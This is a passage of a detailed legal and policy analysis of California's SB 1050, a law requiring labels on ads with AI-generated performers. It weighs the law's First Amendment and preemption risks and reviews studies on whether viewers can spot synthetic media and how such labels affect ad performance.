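3. Does the limit directly advance that interest?
4. Is the limit no more extensive than necessary? The Court later explained that this means a reasonable fit, not the mildest rule anyone can imagine.

*Zauderer* (1985) set a more lenient test for required disclosures than for bans on advertising claims. An Ohio lawyer's newspaper ad promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing fact, reasoning that adding a fact interferes with an advertiser much less than banning a claim. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing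 deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

SB 1050's drafters clearly had *Zauderer* in mind. In the final text on GovBuddy, the Legislature says it intends the label to be "a purely factual commercial disclosure". Section 17610 also disclaims any effect on an ad's "expressive or informational content" beyond the label. These passages show a court what the Legislature intended, but they don't make the label factual.

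The Senate Judiciary Committee considered the First Amendment question in April. It cited both decisions and thought it "seems likely" that the state has a substantial interest in telling consumers about synthetic performers. Its analysis doesn't discuss how heavy the burden on advertisers is or mention *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which challengers would probably cite first.

### SB 1050 under *Zauderer*

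A court would first ask whether the law covers only commercial speech. The skin cream ad clearly is commercial speech, but the statute also covers messages "reasonably expected to induce" a purchase, whoever makes them. Suppose a critic with no ties to the company uses an AI-generated presenter to praise the cream in a video review. The review might fit the statute's definition of an advertisement, but it is ordinary opinion, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, did so in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) after finding that the content moderation reports a state law required weren't commercial speech. A judge could avoid the problem in the critic's case by giving "advertisement" its everyday meaning.

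The label must also be purely factual. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had called the chemical a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed, so the warning gave a misleading picture of the science. SB 1050 also makes businesses disclose something they would rather leave out, but whether a performer is AI-generated is not a scientific dispute, and a company can usually find out by asking whoever made the ad.

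#### Whether the label is controversial

*NIFLA* involved a California law on pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* didn't apply. The notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and the Court called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

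SB 1050's label describes the advertiser's own ad and takes no position on whether companies should hire people, although the replacement of actors by AI is also a current political dispute and the bill's sponsor is on one side of it. The Ninth Circuit has also read *NIFLA* narrowly. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in certain ways could expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. It held that a factual statement doesn't become controversial just because someone can connect it to a controversial issue.

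The Court's other reason could help challengers more. The missing fact in *Zauderer* concerned the terms of the lawyer's services, whereas SB 1050's label gives no information about the cream. A court that confined *Zauderer* to facts about the product would have to apply *Central Hudson* instead. The state could answer that the woman's apparent humanity is part of the sales pitch, so the label corrects an impression the company created. The state's argument seems better to me, though no court appears to have ruled on it for synthetic performers.

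#### Whether the harm is real

The law in *NIFLA* also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court rejected that requirement even assuming that *Zauderer* applied, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

SB 1050 has a similar weakness. Its two-sentence findings cite no survey, complaint or count of ads. In *Zauderer*, however, the Court required no survey because the possibility of deception was self-evident. SB 1050 applies only to figures that create a "realistic impression" of a human performance, so some viewers are bound to mistake them for people. It is much less obvious that this mistake matters when they are buying a product such as face cream.

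TechNet objected that the duty applies "without regard to whether consumers are actually misled". This is true, but it probably doesn't make the duty unconstitutional. In *Milavetz* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that made certain bankruptcy advisers identify themselves in ads as debt relief agencies. The Court didn't require evidence that the law firm challenging the rule had misled anyone. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit extended *Zauderer* to disclosures that serve any substantial interest, not just the prevention of deception. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether that extension is right, and a well-funded advertising group might well ask it to.

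#### Whether the burden is too heavy

The notice required of unlicensed pregnancy centers was a heavy burden. A billboard that read "Choose Life" would also have needed a 29-word statement, in as many as 13 languages. SB 1050's two model sentences are six and five words long, and the advertiser may use similar wording instead.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019) is more worrying for the state. San Francisco required a health warning to fill 20% of certain soda ads. The court blocked the rule because the evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. SB 1050 sets no size, so an on-screen label can take up less than 10% of the picture.

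The law is harder to defend for radio, because reading out the first model sentence takes about a fifth of a 15-second spot, and the advertiser can't say anything else in that time. A spoken label doesn't have to last as long as a written one must stay on screen, and the second model sentence is a little shorter. Still, a judge relying on the soda decision might block the law for the shortest audio ads. TechNet's complaint about "scarce airtime" is therefore a stronger constitutional argument than its complaint that the bill requires labels on ads that deceive no one.

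For most video ads, SB 1050 should pass *Zauderer* fairly comfortably.

### SB 1050 under *Central Hudson*

The outcome is much less certain if a court applies the stricter test. The state could argue at the first step that an unlabeled synthetic performer is itself misleading and so has no constitutional protection. That argument works for Dana, the invented mother who describes an experience nobody had, but much less well for a generated woman who smiles at a box of cereal.

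At the second step, preventing deception is clearly a substantial interest. The state would have more trouble if it had to rely on people's wish to know. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone wasn't a strong enough interest. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, but it is an obvious case for challengers to cite against section 396-b.

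A later decision, *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture* (2014), helps both states. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, partly because many shoppers want to choose American products. A shopper who prefers companies that hire human actors is in a similar position. But the court also relied on the long history of origin labels, and labels for synthetic performers have almost no history.

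At the third step, the state needs evidence that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it, under *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). Exemptions can also count against a law at this step. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, partly because the government allowed the same information on wine and spirits. SB 1050 requires no label on a licensed clone of a celebrity or on a lifelike figure made with older graphics software. Those gaps are hard to explain if the law aims to stop viewers from mistaking a computer's output for a human performance.

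At the fourth step, challengers would point to narrower rules proposed to the Legislature. The Reason Foundation proposed limiting the label to ads that look like real testimonials or professional endorsements, and TechNet proposed limiting it to ads likely to deceive someone about the product. The state could reply that it narrowed the law to prominent performers, and that it only has to show a reasonable fit. I would guess that the law would survive for testimonials and demonstrations, and that its chances are roughly even for silent figures who make no claim.

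#### The jobs motive

Challengers would probably also argue that the Legislature's real aim was to protect actors' jobs. They could quote Ashby, who told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill was necessary "to protect workers and consumers", and Newsom, who described the law as a way of "protecting workers", according to MediaPost.

Courts don't usually strike down a law just because some of its supporters had another motive, but a legislature's stated purpose can count against its law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court reviewed a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs. The legislature had written in its findings that it wanted to counter the drug companies' marketing, and the Court used those findings as evidence that the law targeted particular speakers and their message.

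SB 1050's findings mention only consumers, which makes that argument harder to make. But a court applying *Central Hudson* looks at the interests the state actually puts forward, so California also can't easily defend the label as a jobs measure after leaving jobs out of the statute. That defense would also be awkward because the label would protect jobs only by making customers think less of a lawful product.

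### Election deepfakes and other disclosure disputes

California has already lost a case over labels on AI-generated content. AB 2839, a 2024 law, banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive election communications with malice. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)*, the ban covered the 120 days before an election and sometimes the 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued.

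The law exempted satire only if it carried a label in type at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls said the label would fill his entire screen. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down on First Amendment grounds in August 2025.

That case and SB 1050 both involve realistic AI content and a required notice, but Kohls was mocking a candidate, which is the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly, and AB 2839 banned some content outright. SB 1050 excludes political ads, bans no synthetic content and sets no type size. Part of the 2024 order also helps the state, because Mendez initially left in force a rule requiring spoken disclosures in audio-only content.

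AB 502, a later bill, would have changed the election law by clarifying the details of the disclosure, allowing fewer people to sue and expanding the exception for satire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition still opposed it.

A New York case, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), is closer to SB 1050. Retailers challenged a state law that requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside certain personalized prices. They argued that the notice would make shoppers suspicious of a harmless practice. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case under *Zauderer*, finding the notice factual and uncontroversial. Like SB 1050's label, the notice discloses that a computer did something customers might not expect, whether or not anyone was deceived. But the notice concerns the price, a term of the sale, while SB 1050's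 label concerns only the ad.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, the 2024 law that supplied SB 1050's definition of generative AI, and the case could affect which free-speech test courts apply to SB 1050. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block it, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A ruling for the state would help SB 1050 if the court accepts transparency about AI as a sufficient interest. A ruling for xAI might matter less, because information about how a company built its model is further from ordinary advertising than what SB 1050 requires advertisers to disclose.

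In October 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice challenged a California law that will soon require mental health warnings on social media. It argues that the state can't force companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Advertisers could make the same argument against SB 1050. The state's answer would be easier in their case, because the fact that a performer is AI-generated isn't open to dispute in the way that a platform's harm to teenagers is.

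### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine months before Newsom signed SB 1050. Its goal is a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI in place of differing state laws. According to Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2025), the order gives instructions to several parts of the federal government:

- The Justice Department must create a task force to challenge state AI laws that it thinks interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.
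- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 2026. States with such laws become ineligible for some federal broadband money and may lose other discretionary grants.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules.

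The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) does not repeal any state statute. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but the President's instructions to his own officials do not. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law with a regulation, but only if Congress gave it that power. The order opens with the usual general reference to the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute that lets him cancel state laws. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the President "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

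If the Commerce Department put SB 1050 on its list, California could lose broadband funds, but advertisers would still have to label their ads. The state could argue in court that only Congress may attach such a condition to the money.

The order was also probably not meant for laws like this one. Croke Fairchild calls it "contested" whether a disclosure rule for synthetic performers falls within the order's intended scope, and Davis+Gilbert thought New York's law "may very well survive". The Justice Department would have a weak argument based on interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states, and requiring a label on ads shown to Californians is a much smaller demand.

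### What has followed in the agencies, courts and Congress

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. In its announcement, the FTC argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC commented that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

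Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its theory hardly applies to SB 1050. As Arnold & Porter (2026) explains, the agency wants to use its power over deceptive practices against companies that secretly distort what their AI systems produce. SB 1050 leaves a video model free to produce the same output as before but makes the advertiser add a true sentence to it, which the FTC itself often asks advertisers to do. States have also enforced their own bans on deceptive advertising alongside the FTC's for decades.

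The Justice Department has been more active, but against other kinds of laws. It and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices, which shows that a state may back down without losing a case. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department in August supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people. That filing suggests that the department may oppose even a narrow law with a sympathetic purpose.

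In November, the Justice Department announced a second task force with a different job, which is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

#### The proposals in Congress

Congress could displace SB 1050 with a clear enough statute, but it hasn't passed one. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 amid opposition from both parties. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

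In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have blocked state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 1050 concerns ads, not the development of models, so the draft would most likely not have preempted it.

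Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more specific. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and the reporting of incidents. It would preserve four kinds of state law:

- Laws that apply generally.
- Rules for companies and people that deploy or use AI.
- Protections for minors.
- Rules for the state's own purchases.

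The first category should protect California's False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law, but it might not protect SB 1050, which singles out generative AI. The second category should protect SB 1050 because the skincare company is using a video model. Even if the company built the model itself, the labeling duty would still concern its ad.

In November, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a broad ban on state AI laws looks less likely than it did a year ago.

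The executive order offers consumer protection laws less security. It told officials to leave children's safety, state procurement and data centers out of the preemption law they would propose to Congress, but it didn't exclude consumer protection. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's tracker entry, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says states may still pass stricter laws on those three subjects, though the order itself can't grant or refuse that permission.

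### Section 230 and the takedown rule

SB 1050's takedown requirement may conflict with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act. Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. SB 1050 requires a platform to remove an advertiser's unlabeled video after a court order and penalizes the platform if it doesn't.

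The California Supreme Court reviewed a similar order in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). A lawyer had won a judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp, which wasn't a party to the case, to remove them. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the order. Three justices relied on Section 230, and a fourth agreed with the result for other reasons. Mendez also relied on Section 230 in 2025 when he struck down AB 2655, which was a companion to the election deepfake law and required large platforms to block or label certain content.

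Section 396-b avoids this problem because it exempts advertising media and expressly preserves Section 230's protections. SB 1050 has no such clause. A social network that refused to remove the skin cream ad could therefore have a good defense. A television station couldn't use that defense, because Section 230 covers only online services. Platforms may have little reason to use it either. TechNet's coalition told legislators that it appreciated the amendments limiting liability for companies that distribute ads, and most platforms would probably rather drop one ad than defend it.

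### What the severability clauses would save

SB 1050 has a severability clause, which is meant to preserve as much of the law as possible if part of it is invalid. The clause covers both "provisions" and "applications", so a court could remove a sentence from the statute, or leave the wording intact and forbid the state to enforce it in certain situations.

| If a court rejected | What would probably remain |
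|---|---|
| The takedown rule for online platforms | The advertiser's duty, and the takedown rule for broadcasters |
| The model wording | A duty to disclose the performer in any clear words |
| The label on very short audio ads | The label on video and longer audio ads |
| The label on figures that make no claim | The label on testimonials and demonstrations |
| The advertiser's duty itself | Very little |

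In theory, the takedown rule could still apply to an ad with a synthetic performer and a false price, so "nothing" in the last row is not quite accurate.

The fourth row would be the hardest for a court to carry out. The statute doesn't distinguish figures that make claims from figures that don't, and judges are reluctant to write a new test into a law, particularly one the Legislature considered and rejected. An advertiser might instead win an order that protects only its own ad.

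A challenge to the whole law would be harder to win than a challenge over a single ad. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger who attacks an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The label is easy to defend on an ad in which a synthetic performer demonstrates what a cream does to her skin. An advertiser with a sympathetic example, such as a 15-second radio spot, would have better odds if it sued over that ad alone.

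Croke Fairchild notes that New York's act also has a severability clause. It would preserve less, because almost everything in the new part of section 396-b defines, limits or enforces a single duty. A court could exempt blurred background figures, for instance, and keep the label for the rest, but if it struck down the duty itself, only unused definitions and the 1965 rule about dealers would remain.

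## Whether disclosure informs viewers or protects performers

SB 1050 will have no effects to measure until January 1, 2027, and New York's law has been in force for only six months. None of the experiments described here tested either statute's label, but they do show how plausible the laws' assumptions are. A label can inform viewers only if many of them would otherwise think the performer is human and they notice the label. It can protect actors' work only if it also puts the advertiser at some disadvantage.

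### Telling generated performers from real ones

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a spokesperson ad. They used seven recent video models to make five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and mixed them with real clips. About 118 students, mostly from technical universities, watched the clips without sound. They correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones.

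The researchers call the first figure barely above chance, which slightly understates the students' ability. Someone guessing would call real and generated clips fake at the same rate, but the students called 53% of the generated clips fake and only 24% of the real ones. Still, they missed nearly half the fakes even though they were looking for them and could replay each clip up to ten times. A person half-watching a skin cream ad would probably miss more.

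Detection rates varied widely by model. The students identified as fake 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1, and 25.2% of those that the open-source model LTX 2.3 made from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost as often, so they found the LTX clips about as convincing as real footage.

Two other video studies found accuracy not far above guessing. In Runway's *The Turing Reel*, 1,043 people judged 20 short clips each and were right 57.1% of the time, rising to between 58% and 65% for clips of people. Runway makes the model it tested and benefits from the claim that nobody can spot its videos. However, it used the first version of every clip, while an advertiser would regenerate a clip until details such as the performer's hands looked right. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips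 to 87 people, who were right 60% of the time overall but caught only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from written prompts. There were only six of these clips, showing film, history and nature scenes, so one or two unusual ones could have moved the result.

Two studies of still portraits got very different results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people could tell real portraits from ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 with 85.2% accuracy. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 people. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, made with Midjourney, which probably explains much of the gap. Advertisers will also normally choose the images that look most real.

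Kim and Kim also found that accuracy among people using phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. This matters for ads for wrinkle creams and joint supplements, whose buyers are often older.

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied real display ads on Taboola, a network that places ads on news sites. People rated more than 45% of the AI-generated ads as definitely or likely made by humans. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2, which advertisers were using in the summer of 2023, so the share would probably be higher with today's models.

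#### Voices

Listeners do somewhat better with invented voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments in October 2024 with 50 British listeners in each. In the first, listeners judged invented AI voices to be human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for recordings of real people. In the second, which used AI clones of real speakers, they judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real recordings 62% of the time. The pattern was the same in the third experiment, which mixed all three kinds of voice.

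SB 1050's voice rule therefore leaves out the kind of voice that is more likely to fool people. It requires a label on an invented voice, which listeners can often identify as artificial, but not on a clone of a recognizable person's voice, which they could hardly tell from a real recording.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a larger study, compared 1,768 listeners in 2026 with 472 in 2021. Accuracy on synthetic speech barely changed, going from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1% as listeners more often mistook it for synthetic. Speech from commercial services, the kind an advertiser would most likely buy, was the hardest to detect, with 61.3% accuracy.

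Listeners do better than chance at telling whether a voice is human, but they still mistook more than a third of the commercial synthetic speech for human speech, even when they were listening for it. Both sides of the argument over audio ads therefore overstated their case. Friedlander told lawmakers that listeners "have no idea" whether a voice is human, and TechNet called concern about synthetic performers weakest in audio.

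### Whether viewers notice the label

The most useful study of label design comes from MediaScience, an advertising research company, which tested four labels on 900 Americans. It worked with a marketing institute at Adelaide University and with MediaPet, an AI video platform that MediaScience itself developed, so it has a commercial interest in finding that labels are harmless. Marketing Dive reported these results:

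| Label | Knew the ad was AI-generated | Liked the ad | Had a positive attitude to the brand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |

Text on the screen for the whole ad raised awareness by 13 points, but half of those viewers still didn't know AI had made the ad. The icon had almost no effect on awareness, even though viewers preferred it to the other labels. If MediaScience divided the 900 people evenly, each group had about 180, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

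These results support California's decision to require words. They also make its standard seem demanding, since the disclosure must be one that a reasonable consumer "would notice, read, and comprehend." An advertiser who ran a text label throughout a video would have a strong legal argument, but most viewers might still not take it in. A larger or plainer label than those tested might work better, but neither Marketing Dive nor TV Technology's *Study*, another report on the experiment, gives the labels' wording or size. Having the performer speak the disclosure might also help, though MediaScience didn't test that.

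People notice labels much more often when they are paying attention. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued for a policy, and 97.8% of those who saw an AI label correctly recalled it. The skin cream company's audience has less reason to pay attention.

### What the label changes

A viewer who notices the label might doubt what the ad shows. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments on social media posts with AI-generated images. People who saw a label believed the posts' claims less than those who didn't, a small but clear difference of 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. They were also slightly less willing to share the posts. In an experiment on AI videos, reported in *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, a label made the videos seem less authentic but didn't directly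 change whether people trusted them or meant to share them.

The chatbot experiment found no such effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it, and the results ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion, but viewers normally know that an ad is meant to persuade them. A synthetic performer label tells them instead that AI was used, and that kind of information made no difference in the experiment.

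These results may differ because a chatbot persuades with arguments, which are just as good whoever makes them, while a picture often works as evidence. If so, the label should matter most when a generated woman's clear skin seems to show what a skin cream does, and least when a generated voice reads out a mattress discount. None of these experiments compared those two cases directly.

#### Clicks and purchases

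The largest reported harm to advertisers from disclosure comes from research at New York University and Emory University. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made entirely with generative AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but telling consumers about the AI cut the click-through rate (the share of people shown an ad who click on it) by 31.5%. The Decoder reports that the 31.5% figure comes from a field test rather than a survey.

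MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes a second paper, by Patil and Rice, that combines eight studies, some with data from Meta. Disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points because people thought little effort had gone into the ads and assumed the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker for brands that advertised their machine-driven efficiency.

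The 2.23-point drop is absolute and the 31.5% drop is relative, so the two can't be compared directly. The average click-through rate in Exner and colleagues' Taboola data was 0.71%, so a drop of 2.23 points would be impossible there. The ads in Patil and Rice's study must have had a much higher starting rate.

MediaScience, in contrast, found no significant harm to brand choice, recognition, attitude or liking. Study design probably explains much of the difference. MediaScience's respondents had agreed to watch an ad and then answered questions about it, while people in a field test can scroll past. Clicking also takes some interest in the product, and a small doubt may be enough to prevent it. With about 180 people in each group, the study could also have missed a fall of several points in brand attitude, so its results don't fully support TV Technology's headline claim that labeling does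 not hurt performance.

A randomized trial of anti-vaping ads for young people, *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, also found that labeling the source made no significant difference to how effective people thought the ads were. But a quarter of the participants failed a check on the experimental conditions, and the ads were health warnings, so the result is weak evidence about ads that sell products such as skin cream.

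There is less evidence on how disclosure affects purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers toward certain products. An explicit disclosure lowered their success rate by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The disclosure was about what the chatbot was promoting, not whether a performer exists.

#### Wording

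The way an advertiser describes its use of AI may affect how much disclosure hurts the ad. In a small pilot study that MediaCat also reports, people aged 18 to 30 trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they found cheap and lazy. In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) used biometric measurements to study the wording and timing of labels, and they write that even a small label can affect where viewers look and how they feel. SB 1050 gives advertisers little room to soften the wording, because the disclosure has to stay close to one of two blunt model sentences.

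A legal requirement might make the label less damaging. Across four studies, *More Than Saying “It's AI”* found that explaining AI's role in an ad improved people's attitudes toward the ad, especially when they saw a sign that the advertiser was complying with regulation. An advertiser could add "Disclosure required by California law" beneath the label. Viewers might then see the label as routine rather than as an admission.

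#### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that many people care about synthetic performers regardless of the product. A May 2026 Gallup survey of 3,270 adults found that 62% of Americans consider AI-created people or voices in ads unacceptable even when the business clearly discloses them, according to EMARKETER's *Young Consumers Are Most Likely to Say Businesses Using AI* (2026). In Britain, YouGov found that 94% want companies to disclose AI-generated actors, and 76% of people who have seen them in ads don't like them.

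This supports the union's argument that casting matters to consumers. It is weaker evidence about what they will buy, because people often click on AI-generated ads when they don't recognize them as AI. In the Taboola data, AI-generated images performed about as well as human-made ones overall, and better when they didn't look like AI. That advantage disappeared when people thought the image looked artificial. A label could have a similar effect by telling viewers that the image is AI-generated.

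### Too many labels and missing ones

Like TechNet, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, warns of "label fatigue" in its disclosure framework, according to MediaPost. The warning is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to show the same people labeled ads for weeks and see whether they noticed the labels less often. MediaScience's results suggest that awareness would be low even before any fatigue set in, since half the viewers were unaware of the AI after seeing the most effective label.

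Viewers may come to treat a missing label as proof that a performer is human. In California they would often be wrong, because licensed clones and older computer graphics need no label and some advertisers will break the law. Such a viewer could be more confident that a clone is human than before SB 1050.

In the speech comparison, listeners in 2026 wrongly called more than a third of real recordings fake. This points to a different risk, that voice actors can lose credibility because synthetic voices exist. Reliable labeling could make an unlabeled voice easier to believe, but only if most advertisers complied and people knew roughly what the law covers. Neither is certain in the first year. A company that hires a human actor could also say so in the ad, since SB 1050 does not prohibit it.

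### Whether the label protects performers' work

Supporters assume that the label will make synthetic performers less attractive to advertisers, who will then hire more human actors. For that to happen, viewers have to notice the label and respond badly to it, and the advertiser has to lose more business than it saves by not hiring an actor.

Exner and colleagues describe AI-generated ads as orders of magnitude cheaper to create than human-made ones. Suppose the skincare company would save $20,000 by generating an actress instead of filming one, and each click on the ad brings in $2 of profit. By NYU Stern's figures, for every 1,000 clicks on the filmed ad, the generated one might get as many as 1,190. If the label cut that by 31.5%, about 815 would remain. The company would lose 185 clicks, worth $370, for every 1,000 the filmed ad would have brought.

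At that rate, hiring her is worth the money only if the filmed ad would get more than about 54,000 clicks. The label might therefore change a national brand's decision but not that of a small shop, which might never have hired an actress anyway. The calculation assumes that both NYU figures apply to the same ad, and neither is specific to synthetic performers. If MediaScience is right that the label doesn't hurt the ad's performance, the company should generate the woman whatever the campaign's size.

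The laws' two aims, informing viewers and protecting performers, are therefore hard to achieve together. MediaScience's chief executive, Duane Varan, called labeling "a win-win proposition" because viewers learn about the AI and the advertiser loses nothing. If he is right, labels would serve the consumer purpose in SB 1050's findings but give advertisers no reason to hire actors. Stronger evidence that labels reduce clicks would improve performers' prospects, but it would also give advertisers more reason to avoid the label.

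#### How advertisers can avoid the label

The skincare company could avoid disclosure without hiring a person by showing the jar alone, using a cartoon, or, in California, probably using a still photograph. In California it could often also avoid disclosure by moving generated people into the background, so SB 1050 gives almost no protection to extras. New York's law gives them slightly more, because it probably covers background figures.

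The company could also avoid the label by licensing a recognizable digital replica of a real model. Lavan and colleagues' results suggest that a cloned voice may be more convincing than an invented one. Licensing is better for the model than being replaced by someone who doesn't exist, because she can refuse or negotiate a fee. But if one day of scanning supplies the images for 500 product photos, she may lose weeks of later work, and so may the photographer, stylist and makeup artist. The label could therefore preserve some payments to performers but not many days of work.

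Replica deals would probably favor people who are already well known. Advertisers have a reason to pay for a famous face, and they may be unsure whether an unknown model is "recognizable" enough for her replica to avoid the label.

#### Responses to New York's law

The IAB framework, the advertising industry's published response, recommends disclosure only where the use of AI could mislead consumers. It cites the 31.5% drop in clicks as a reason not to label other uses. This advice may be sensible where no law applies, but an advertiser who followed it in New York could still owe a penalty.

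None of the studies described here measured how many advertisers have added labels, switched to replicas or gone back to hiring actors since New York's law took effect.

Measuring whether the label protects acting jobs would be difficult even with good data. Researchers could compare commercial casting before and after June 9, 2026, the effective date of New York's law, but generated performers are also becoming cheaper and more convincing, so acting jobs could decline even if the label saved some of them. Comparing New York actors with those in other states could miss much of the effect, because the law applies to where an ad is seen, and a company may film the same ad in Los Angeles or Vancouver. It would be better to compare similar brands that do and don't advertise in New York, using records of how each made its ads. SAG-AFTRA's payment records could supply some of this information for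 union commercials, but not for the many small online ads that never employed a union actor.
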